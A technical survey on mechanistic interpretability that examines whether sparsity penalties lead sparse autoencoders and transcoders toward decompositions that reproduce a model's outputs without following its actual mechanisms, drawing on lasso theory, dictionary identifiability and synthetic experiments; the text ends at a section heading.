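# Do Sparsity Penalties Bias Sparse Autoencoders and Transcoders Toward Unfaithful Decompositions?

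## Sparse dictionaries, transcoders and what faithfulness means

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are auxiliary neural networks that researchers train to describe what goes on inside a larger network, usually a language model. They are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained networks have learned. The larger network's activity consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers at every layer, and these tools rewrite it as a short list of active features. A feature is a direction in that activity, or a unit of the auxiliary network, meant to stand for one concept or one step of a computation. The training objective combines a reconstruction term, which is low when the output matches the activity it should reproduce, with a sparsity term, which is low when few features are active. The sparsity term keeps the description short enough for a person to read,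 but it may also give a wrong description a better score than a right one if the wrong one reproduces the model's behaviour with fewer features.

### Layers, neurons and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write layer $l$ as two additions. With the token index left out, they are

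$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. In its simplest form, the MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the MLP's neurons. Every sublayer adds its output to the running vector, so that vector is always a sum of what the earlier sublayers have contributed. Researchers call it the residual stream and say that sublayers "read from" it and "write to"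 it.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation. The usual account is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that did this, with some interference between the features.

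*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case of superposition. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, share the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers the second. This readout is wrong only when both features are on, which happens with probability $p^2$, or one input in ten thousand if $p$ is 0.01. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 99% for that $p$, whereas the best linear readout recovers at most half.

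So sharing works because features are rarely active. This gives the sparsity term a justification besides readability. If most of the model's features are inactive on any given input, a method that looks for explanations with few active parts has some chance of finding them. That the model's features are sparse is a hypothesis, and a dictionary trained with a sparsity penalty will look sparse whether or not it is true.

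### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) maps an activity vector $x$ of $n$ numbers to a much longer vector $f$ of $M$ latents, most of them zero, and then maps $f$ back to an estimate of $x$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the general form:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

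$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

Each latent has a direction in the model's activations, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the latent's value sets how much of that direction is added to the estimate. The function $\sigma$ sets weak latents to zero, $S$ measures how far $f$ is from sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents each on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

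Without the sparsity term $S$, a dictionary could reconstruct its input perfectly and teach us nothing. For example, a dictionary with $2n$ latents can hold $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$ for each of the $n$ coordinates, then recover $x_i$ by subtracting the second from the first. A wide dictionary can be accurate in endless ways, and which one training finds depends mostly on the sparsity term.

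Researchers want to keep L0 small. L0, written $\lVert f \rVert_0$, is the number of latents active on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. Because this count changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for training. The original remedy was the L1 penalty, $\lVert f \rVert_1 = \sum_i |f_i|$, which does have one. This penalty grows with the size of each activation, so it pushes active latents below their proper values, an effect known as shrinkage. It can also fall without the latents becoming any sparser, because halving every latent and doubling the decoder columns halves the penalty but leaves the output unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing the decoder columns at unit length or by multiplying each latent in the penalty by the length of its column.

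Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from its interpretability team, described a penalty of the form $(A/B)\tanh(Bx)$ on each latent. The penalty rises like L1 near zero and then flattens out, so a strongly active latent is penalized hardly more than a moderately active one, and the total is closer to a count of active latents. The first trials gave better accuracy at a given L0, but the team dropped the idea because the latents were harder to interpret and many were active far too often. The penalty returned in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) as $\lambda \sum_i \tanh(c\,|f_i|\,\lVert W_{d,i} \rVert)$, where $W_{d,i}$ is the latent's decoder column, combined with a different activation function.

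That function is JumpReLU, $\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$, where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. It leaves values above a learned threshold $\theta$ unchanged and sets values below it to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained it directly against L0. The loss on a single input has no slope in $\theta$, but the average loss does, so they estimated that slope.

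TopK drops the sparsity penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, setting the rest to zero. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, argued that some inputs contain more than others, so they kept the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs. Their dictionary used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. Neither method penalizes individual latents, but both still push toward using few of them, because they rule out any decomposition that needs more latents than the limit allows.

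### From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE reproduces its own input. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, through the same kind of wide and mostly silent set of latents. The version of Dunefsky and colleagues minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z(x) \rVert_1,$$

where $z$ holds the latents and $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. The change looks slight, but it was made for a reason.

 

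Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP and another after it, and wants to know how the earlier latents produce a later one. Every path runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of a connection depends on the rest of the input. In Dunefsky and colleagues' example, an experiment on one sentence might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but it would not show whether English surnames do so too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

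A transcoder puts the nonlinearity inside the latents. The direct contribution of latent $i$ in one layer to latent $j$ in a later layer is then a plain product,

$$z_i(x) \times \big(d_i \cdot e_j\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of the earlier latent and $e_j$ the encoder vector of the later one. The first factor varies with the input. The second is a constant that anyone can read off the weights once training is over, and it appears to describe how the model behaves in general. Shi and colleagues add the necessary qualification: the constant is a property of the transcoder, and carries over to the model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP. No one has supplied a bound on how far the approximation error distorts these connections.

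In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), the latents of a layer contribute to that layer's MLP output and to nothing else. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

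where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the latents of layer $\ell'$. All layers train together, on the summed reconstruction error plus a tanh penalty. The penalty charges each latent once, according to its activation and the joint length of all its decoder vectors.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are attractive because they give shorter circuits than per-layer transcoders (PLTs). On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' PLTs gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. Their CLT collapsed these into latents at layer 1. The PLTs also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another from layer to layer, which the CLT graph did not show. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the model does work this way, the CLT has left out part of its computation.

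Both kinds are in regular use. According to Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, the open Circuit Tracer library started with PLTs and later added CLTs, and EleutherAI and Goodfire built their own tools for CLTs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits in the Qwen-3 models with PLTs of 163,840 latents.

### How to read a circuit

Replacing the model's MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original when run from start to finish. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer model using their largest CLT, which had 10 million latents. Its most likely next token matched the original's on half of their test prompts, which they had chosen to exclude easy cases.

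To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and add back the transcoders' reconstruction errors at every layer and token. The input to each latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, and these contributions form a graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt tokens, the candidate outputs and the errors. The weight of an edge is the activation of the source latent times the strength of its connection to the target. They then prune the nodes that have little influence on the output.

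One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote saying each word's first letter, and these feed others that promote "DAG". Strictly, the graph describes the local replacement model, though it reads like an account of the original model's reasoning. The two models' outputs match exactly because the researchers added the errors back. They would match just as exactly with bad transcoders, so the match is no evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

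### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers use "faithfulness" for different properties. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a decomposition faithful when its reconstruction error is small. Dunefsky and colleagues label the squared error the "faithfulness loss", but they evaluate a transcoder by putting it into the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token, which tests whether the output is preserved. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" for a stronger property, that the replacement produces the output through the same mechanisms as the original model.

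Lower reconstruction error does not always mean that the model's output is better preserved. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and corrected the result with a learned linear map. This kept the next-token probabilities closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although the reconstruction error was substantially higher. They trained the map partly on those probabilities, which gives the neurons some advantage. Even so, a dictionary can evidently use capacity to reconstruct activity that has little effect on the model's output.

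The difference between preserving an output and preserving the mechanism that produces it is harder to see, but sorting algorithms illustrate it. Given the list 3, 4, 1, 2, selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, giving 1, 4, 3, 2, then repeats this for each later position. Bubble sort goes along the list swapping neighbours that are out of order, giving 3, 1, 2, 4 after one pass, then repeats on everything but the settled end. Both algorithms sort every list correctly, so we can't distinguish them by comparing their inputs and outputs. But they give different results if we overwrite the first number with a 9 after the first round. Selection sort never returns to that position and ends with 9, 2, 3, 4, while bubble sort moves the 9 along and ends with 1, 2, 9, 4.

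This is why Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing the replacement and the original in the same way and comparing the responses. They also note that a CLT with zero error on its training data could have learned a fundamentally different function. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to the model organism that a biologist studies in place of the real one. Any finding is first a finding about the substitute, and may not hold for the original. The paper describes the field as judging CLTs by their outputs alone, which is a little unfair to work that intervenes on the original model, but its argument applies to any test in which two different mechanisms would give the same result. Shi and colleagues likewise treat functional substitution and mechanistic faithfulness as separate levels of evidence. For mechanistic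 faithfulness, they ask that an account predict the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

### Olah's two distinctions

The sorting comparison comes from *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note whose claims Olah asks readers to treat with low confidence. Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that the field underestimated the significance of moving from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models representation. Its latents are coordinates for the activity at one place in the network. If they have clear meanings and account for that activity, they are a valid description of what it contains, even if the model's computation looks messy in those coordinates.

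A transcoder models computation, so clear latents and low error are not enough to make it faithful. It may compute its output differently from the MLP and match the MLP's output only on the kind of data used in training. The two could then diverge on unfamiliar inputs, where an explanation would be most useful. SAEs can be held to a looser standard only as long as people use their latents to describe content, a limit Olah does not dwell on. Anyone who treats an SAE latent as a variable in the model's own algorithm is making a claim about computation, and can be wrong in the same way.

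Olah sees one safeguard against unfaithfulness in the requirement that each transcoder reproduce the model's true activity after a single nonlinear step. This leaves little room to compute the activity differently, just as two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. But in the same note he constructs a small network in which a transcoder is still unfaithful. The safeguard is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The activity must still match at every layer, but latents from much earlier layers can supply it, so a match at layer 10 does not imply that any computation happened at layer 10.

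He also separates faithfulness from simplicity, which is whether a description captures the mechanism in the cleanest way. If the model represents some quantity as a continuous curve and the dictionary covers the curve with many separate latents, the description can be accurate but tedious to use. Ameisen and colleagues found something similar with twelve prompts they wrote that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No latent was active on all twelve, and each covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs the word. Olah thinks poor simplicity makes understanding harder, while poor faithfulness defeats the purpose, though he grants that many complaints about these tools involve both.

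### The question in exact terms

A sparsity term is an attempt to obtain simplicity, and the worry is that it does so at the expense of faithfulness. Let dictionary $A$ follow the model's own steps and dictionary $B$ reach the same outputs by other steps. Write $E$ for reconstruction error and $S$ for sparsity cost, both averaged over the training data. If $E_A = E_B$, the losses differ by $\lambda(S_A - S_B)$ and by nothing else, so $B$ has the lower loss whenever it is sparser. It can even afford to be less accurate, as long as

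$$E_B - E_A < \lambda\,(S_A - S_B).$$

The objective depends on the model's intermediate steps only through $E$. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that, in CLTs, common sparsity penalties can favour circuits that match the model's behaviour but hide the real pathway.

The inequality does not show whether such a $B$ exists for a real model, or whether training would find it. A wrong circuit is also not enough to show that the penalty is at fault, since a dictionary can go wrong because it has too few latents or was trained on too little data. The most direct evidence comes from changing only the sparsity term while holding the data, the architecture and the number of latents fixed. If the penalty is responsible, strengthening it should make the wrong mechanism more common, and weakening it should restore the right one.

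## What the mathematics says about sparsity penalties

The main argument for a sparsity penalty is that it helps choose among the many dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. If a code $z$ reconstructs an activity vector as $Dz$, then for any of the infinitely many invertible matrices $R$, the dictionary $DR^{-1}$ with the code $Rz$ gives the same output, because $(DR^{-1})(Rz) = Dz$.

Sparsity removes most of this freedom. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and only one is active at a time, at strength 1, so the true code is $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. If we rotate both dictionary directions by 45 degrees, the reconstruction stays perfect, but every code now has two entries of size 0.71. L0 rises from 1 to 2, and the L1 norm from 1 to 1.41. Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that most rotations destroy sparsity when examples tend to activate one coordinate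 at a time, so the data single out a set of directions. Zhao adds that if two true features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can separate them without further assumptions.

### When sparse recovery works

Suppose for now that the dictionary is known and that the activity is exactly $Dz$ for some sparse $z$. The classical conditions for finding $z$ depend on how much the directions overlap. Let $\mu$, the coherence, be the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length directions. If the true code has $k$ active latents and

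$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

then it is the sparsest exact code, and minimising the L1 norm among exact codes will find it. With $\mu = 0.1$ the guarantee covers up to five active latents.

The guarantee covers few active latents by the standards of SAEs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 40 latents active on each input. The coherence of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions cannot be lower than about 0.033, and even at that value the guarantee covers at most 15 active latents.

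Recovery can still succeed beyond this bound, which covers the worst case. Another classical condition, the restricted isometry property, requires every sparse code to keep nearly its own length when decoded:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

Checking this condition requires going through every combination of latents, which is infeasible for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data. They prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both meet this weaker condition, their error is low enough and the data is varied enough. This result concerns agreement between training runs, which would also occur if the objective favoured the same wrong answer every time.

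### Shrinkage

A simple case gives the exact amount of shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Suppose a single latent $x$ has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus its own value, $(x-2)^2 + x$. The derivative, $2(x-2) + 1$, is zero at $x = 1.5$. The loss there is 1.75, while the correct answer costs 2. For a target $a > 0$ and a penalty weight $\lambda$, the minimum of $(x-a)^2 + \lambda x$ over non-negative $x$ is at

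$$x = \max\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right).$$

The penalty reduces every active latent by the same amount, so weak ones lose proportionally more. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent that should be 5 loses a tenth of its value, one that should be 1 loses half, and any that should be below 0.5 becomes zero. The formula is exact when the active directions are perpendicular, but the shifts affect one another when the directions overlap.

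Shrinkage makes a latent's activation too small, but the latent still fires on the right inputs and points in the right direction. Selection errors, where the wrong latents fire, damage an explanation more. So do direction errors, where a latent stands for something the model does not represent as a unit. Researchers developed Gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly), JumpReLU and TopK partly to correct shrinkage, but correct activation sizes do not rule out selection or direction errors.

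Shrinkage can also occur without a sparsity penalty. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse SAEs trained on reconstruction alone. In one of their examples, three features with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. Those two mostly cancel, so the SAE reports 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Features with those values would produce the same activation vector, so no method given only this vector could distinguish the two cases. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where inputs almost never contain more than one active feature.

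### What L1 and L0 charge for

Unlike L1, L0 penalizes spreading one feature over several identical latents. If two latents have the same direction, the L1 penalty is 2 whether one is active at strength 2 or both are active at strength 1. The L0 penalty is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

L1 and L0 penalties can both favor using a single latent for two features that the model handles separately. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ have perpendicular unit-length directions and are both active at strength 1. With one latent for each feature, the penalty is 2 under either L1 or L0. A single latent pointing along the diagonal reproduces the same activity at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to 1.41 under L1 and 1 under L0. If the two features also occur alone, the dictionary needs three latents instead of two, so the merged latent is worthwhile only if the pair is common enough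 and there are latents to spare. Feature absorption, in which a specific latent represents part of what a general latent would otherwise represent, reduces the penalty in a similar way.

The merged latent is an instance of something general. For non-negative latents with unit-length directions, the triangle inequality gives

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\rVert \le \sum_i z_i ,$$

so no exact code can have an L1 cost below the length of the activity vector. A latent that points straight at that vector reaches this minimum, and its L0 is 1. With an unlimited number of latents, then, the cheapest perfect dictionary has a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data and describes no shared structure at all. Only the limited size of the dictionary stands in the way.

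### When L1 selects the wrong variables

Statisticians have studied L1 selection for decades under the name of the lasso, a form of regression that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Xb\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert b\rVert_1 .$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, the columns of $X$ are candidate variables, and the lasso selects the variables with nonzero coefficients in $b$. Finding a sparse code for a fixed dictionary is the same problem, where $y$ is the activity, the columns of $X$ are the dictionary directions, and $b$ contains the latents.

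The central result is the irrepresentable condition. Let $X_A$ contain the columns of the variables that truly matter and let $s$ be the signs of their coefficients. The condition is that every other column $x_j$ satisfies

$$\big|\,x_j^\top X_A (X_A^\top X_A)^{-1} s\,\big| < 1 .$$

Put simply, the condition is that the irrelevant variables must not correlate too strongly with the relevant ones (*Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, 2008). Without noise, this is almost exactly what the lasso needs to select only true variables, according to *Constraints and Conditions* (2016).

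If the active directions are perpendicular and their coefficients positive, the left-hand side is the absolute value of the sum of a candidate's overlaps with them. The merged latent for $a$ and $b$ overlaps each of them by 0.71. The sum is 1.41, so the condition fails, and L1 selects the merged latent even though the two correct latents are available. Many small overlaps can also make the condition fail. With 40 active directions, a candidate that overlaps each of them by only 0.03 has a sum of 1.2.

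This matters more for selecting the right variables than for estimating their coefficients. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that when the condition fails, the lasso selects the wrong set of variables, but its coefficients can still converge to the true ones in squared error. A circuit graph depends on the selected set, since every false selection can become a node. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) attributes the lasso's many false positives to how restrictive the condition is in high dimensions.

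The lasso can select false variables even when the variables are uncorrelated. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables, 200 of which had a large effect. Ranking the variables by their ordinary least-squares estimates put all 200 at the top. The lasso adds variables as its penalty weakens. Over 100 simulations, it selected the first false variable after about 32 true ones on average. By the time it had selected all 200 true variables, about 15% of its selections were false.

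Shrinkage causes errors in which variables are selected, as well as in their size. The penalty shrinks the coefficients of the true variables, so part of their effect remains unexplained, and this remainder behaves like noise. Some irrelevant variable will correlate with it by chance and enter the model. Su and colleagues prove that the lasso faces this trade-off between missed and false variables even in noiseless data, and that an L0 penalty avoids it.

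Their theorem applies when the share of variables that matter stays fixed as the number of variables grows. It does not contradict earlier results that guarantee perfect selection when the true variables are strong and number fewer than roughly $n/(2\log p)$, for $n$ observations and $p$ candidates. For the Pythia dictionaries, with $n = 768$ dimensions and $p = 4{,}096$ latents, this limit is about 46, slightly above the 40 latents active on each input. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes random, independent directions and very large problems, but by this estimate SAEs are near the limit of what L1 can do rather than far beyond it.

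### When the dictionary is learned as well

An SAE has to learn its directions as well as its codes, and the lasso results cover only the codes. For the directions, *Dictionary Identification* (2009) distinguishes local from global identifiability. The true dictionary is locally identifiable if it is a local minimum of the objective, meaning that no small change to it improves the objective. It is globally identifiable if, in addition, no different dictionary does as well or better.

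*Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) gives an almost exact condition for the true dictionary to be a local minimum of the L1 objective, for dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions. In one of its cases, two directions overlap by $\mu$, all other pairs are perpendicular, and each feature is active independently with probability $p$. The true dictionary is then a local minimum if $|\mu| < 1 - p$, and it is not one if $|\mu| > 1 - p$. With an overlap of 0.7, for example, it is a local minimum when each feature is active on a fifth of inputs. It is not one when each is active on two fifths, so training that started from the true dictionary could lower its loss by moving away from it.

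When all $K$ directions overlap equally and exactly $s$ features are active, the condition becomes

$$\sqrt{s}\,|\mu| < 1 - \frac{s-1}{K-1}.$$

For 1,000 directions and 40 active features, this allows overlaps up to about 0.15. That is reassuring for rare, fairly distinct features, but the data in this model lack the many correlations between features found in real text.

SAEs also have more latents than dimensions. For that case, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, proved that sparse coding has, with high probability, a local minimum close to the true dictionary, even with noise and outliers in the data. This leaves open whether other minima are better, or easier for training to reach. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) reported that there were still no global identifiability results for L1 minimisation. *Taming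 Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions under which features are identifiable even when their number is unknown and exceeds the number of dimensions. One condition is a limit on how many features each input contains.

Classical methods also solve a small minimisation problem for every input, while an SAE computes its code with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Nelson and colleagues measured the effect of this shortcut. They generated data from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions with 40 active at a time, then trained SAEs that kept the 40 latents largest in absolute value. The overlap in active latents between two training runs (those active in both, as a share of those active in either) was 49%. When they discarded the encoders and computed codes from the same dictionaries with a standard search algorithm, the overlap rose to 91%. An encoder that refined its code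 in five steps reached 99.7%. All of these codes had 40 active latents, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder rather than the sparsity requirement. On real Pythia activations, the refined encoder lowered the reconstruction error but made the runs agree less, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to optimisation difficulties.

### One framework for SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat all the main kinds of dictionary as one problem. A dictionary reads an input $x_p$ and predicts a target $x_r$, with the loss

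$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_r - W_D\,\sigma(W_E\, x_p)\rVert^2 .$$

SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders all fit this form. A crosscoder is a dictionary shared between several layers or models, and its input and target are both the concatenated activations of those layers or models. The function $\sigma$ either leaves each latent unchanged or sets it to zero, as ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK do. The loss in this analysis has no L1 or L0 term, so any pressure toward sparsity has to come from $\sigma$.

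They assume that input and target are both linear combinations of the same true features, $x_p = W_p x$ and $x_r = W_r x$, and that features are so rare that inputs with two of them hardly count. The loss then breaks up into one term per feature. It is zero exactly when

$$w_r^d = W_D\,\sigma(W_E\, w_p^d) \quad \text{for every feature } d,$$

where $w_p^d$ and $w_r^d$ are the feature's directions in the input and the target. Many dictionaries satisfy these equations, including some that recover no true feature.

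For example, let the features be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let two latents respond to the first with the values 2 and 1 and to the second with 1 and 2. The decoder directions $(2/3, -1/3)$ and $(-1/3, 2/3)$ then reconstruct both features perfectly, although each latent responds to both features and neither direction matches one. But this dictionary uses two latents for each feature, while the true one uses one, so an L0 penalty would be higher for it, as would an L1 penalty that accounts for the length of the decoder directions. A Top-1 rule would exclude it, because a single active latent can reproduce a feature only if its decoder direction points along that feature. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against trusting reconstruction alone, and in this case an argument for sparsity.

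Tang and colleagues also describe spurious minima, where training can get stuck. For example, with the same two features, two latents, and a Top-1 rule after a ReLU, suppose the first latent has encoder weights $(1, 1)$, so it fires for both features, and decoder direction $(1/2, 1/2)$. The second latent is dead, meaning it never fires. The output is then $(1/2, 1/2)$ whichever feature is present. The squared error is $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$ for each feature, or 1 in total.

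The gradient at this point is zero because the first feature pulls the decoder toward $(1, 0)$ as hard as the second pulls it toward $(0, 1)$, the encoder weights are already optimal for that decoder, and the dead latent receives no gradient. One latent serving both features cannot get the total loss below 1, so improving further requires reviving the dead latent. The correct dictionary has zero loss, so the objective favours it, but the optimiser fails to find it. Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common, but not that training usually ends in one. In an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting dead latents lowered the final loss, as their account predicts.

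### Feature anchoring

Their remedy, feature anchoring, fixes part of the dictionary in advance. It adds a cost for any distance between the first $k$ latents and $k$ feature directions that the researcher already knows:

$$\lambda_{\text{anchor}}\Big(\lVert W_E^{(1:k)} - \tilde{W}_p^\top\rVert^2 + \lVert W_D^{(1:k)} - \tilde{W}_r\rVert^2\Big).$$

They tested it on synthetic data with 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions, using dictionaries of 16,000 latents. They used 100 of the features as anchors and excluded these from the scores. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a similarity above 0.95 to that of some latent.

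| Dictionary | Recovered without anchoring | Recovered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0% |
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE (trained at several sparsity levels at once) | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% |

The gains from anchoring are small compared with the differences between dictionary types, and the sparsity limit also mattered more than anchoring. In this setting, TopK SAEs with stricter sparsity recovered more of the true features. Without anchoring, they recovered 86.7% with 128 latents active per input, 93.9% with 64 and all of them with 32. The data contained about ten active features per input.

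The gain looked larger on image embeddings from CLIP, where anchoring 30 directions raised a TopK SAE's recovery from 0% to 24%. The true features of these embeddings are unknown, so Tang and colleagues used the average embedding of each image class instead, both as anchors and to measure recovery. In another experiment, they report that an anchored ReLU SAE recovered 85.5% of features with an average best similarity of 0.29, but these figures cannot both be right if the recovery threshold was anywhere near 0.95.

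### What the assumptions exclude

The extreme-sparsity assumption is stronger than it looks. With $n$ features, each active with probability $q$, Tang and colleagues bound the gap between the true loss and their simplified one by $n^2 C q^2$, where $C$ is the largest squared error on any input. They state the bound for $q \le 1/n$, but at $q = 1/n$ it equals $C$, which is uninformative, so the bound is useful only when $q$ is much smaller than $1/n$. In their benchmark, $q$ is 0.01 and the bound is $100\,C$.

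A sparsity penalty favors merged latents only when two features are active at once, so an analysis that in effect allows one active feature at a time also leaves out this case. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independent features and that some features in real networks are not single linear directions.

The linear assumption also limits what the theory can show about transcoders. If the input and target contain the same features at the same strengths, the MLP between them has computed nothing new. The theory can therefore address whether a transcoder finds the right directions, but not whether it follows the right steps, which mechanistic faithfulness requires. Classical results on dictionary learning have the same limitation because they don't address computation.

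### No guarantee of faithfulness

The wrong dictionaries in the unified theory have the same loss as the true one or a higher loss, under an objective without a sparsity penalty. They show that a low loss does not guarantee a faithful dictionary. Showing that a penalty drives dictionaries away from a faithful one requires a case where the penalty gives a wrong dictionary a lower loss than the true one. The merged latent is one such case, and others lie beyond Wu and Yu's boundary. Whether such cases arise in practice depends on how often a model's features occur together, how much their directions overlap and how many spare latents the dictionary has. Researchers choose the number of latents, but they do not know the other two quantities for a language model, so theory alone cannot settle the question.

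## Synthetic data: dictionaries trained at the wrong sparsity level

Researchers can set how often features occur together in artificially generated activity. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this to learn what happens when an SAE's L0 differs from the number of features that are actually active. A lower L0 gave the wrong features in these experiments. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, assuming that a lower value only makes the description shorter and somewhat less accurate.

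### Five features

Each artificial input is a weighted sum of perpendicular unit-length directions $f_i$, which are the true features:

$$x = \sum_i m_i f_i, \qquad m_i = a_i\,\text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise that makes the feature's strength vary around $\mu_i$. A correlation matrix controls which features tend to be active together. The true L0 is the average number of active features. The SAE has one latent for every feature and the feature directions do not overlap, so these are about the easiest conditions for an SAE.

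The smallest test used five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, $f_0$, was positively correlated with each of the other four, and there were no other correlations. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features exactly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered the L0 to 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average L0 over a batch. They started this run from the correct dictionary, so a bad starting point could not explain any errors. Training still moved the latents away from the correct dictionary. The latents for the other four features each took on a component of $f_0$, but no component of each other's features. When the correlations were negative instead, the four latents took on a negative component of $f_0$.

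Negative correlations are probably the bigger problem for language models, because most topics in text are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative Harry Potter component.

### Fifty features

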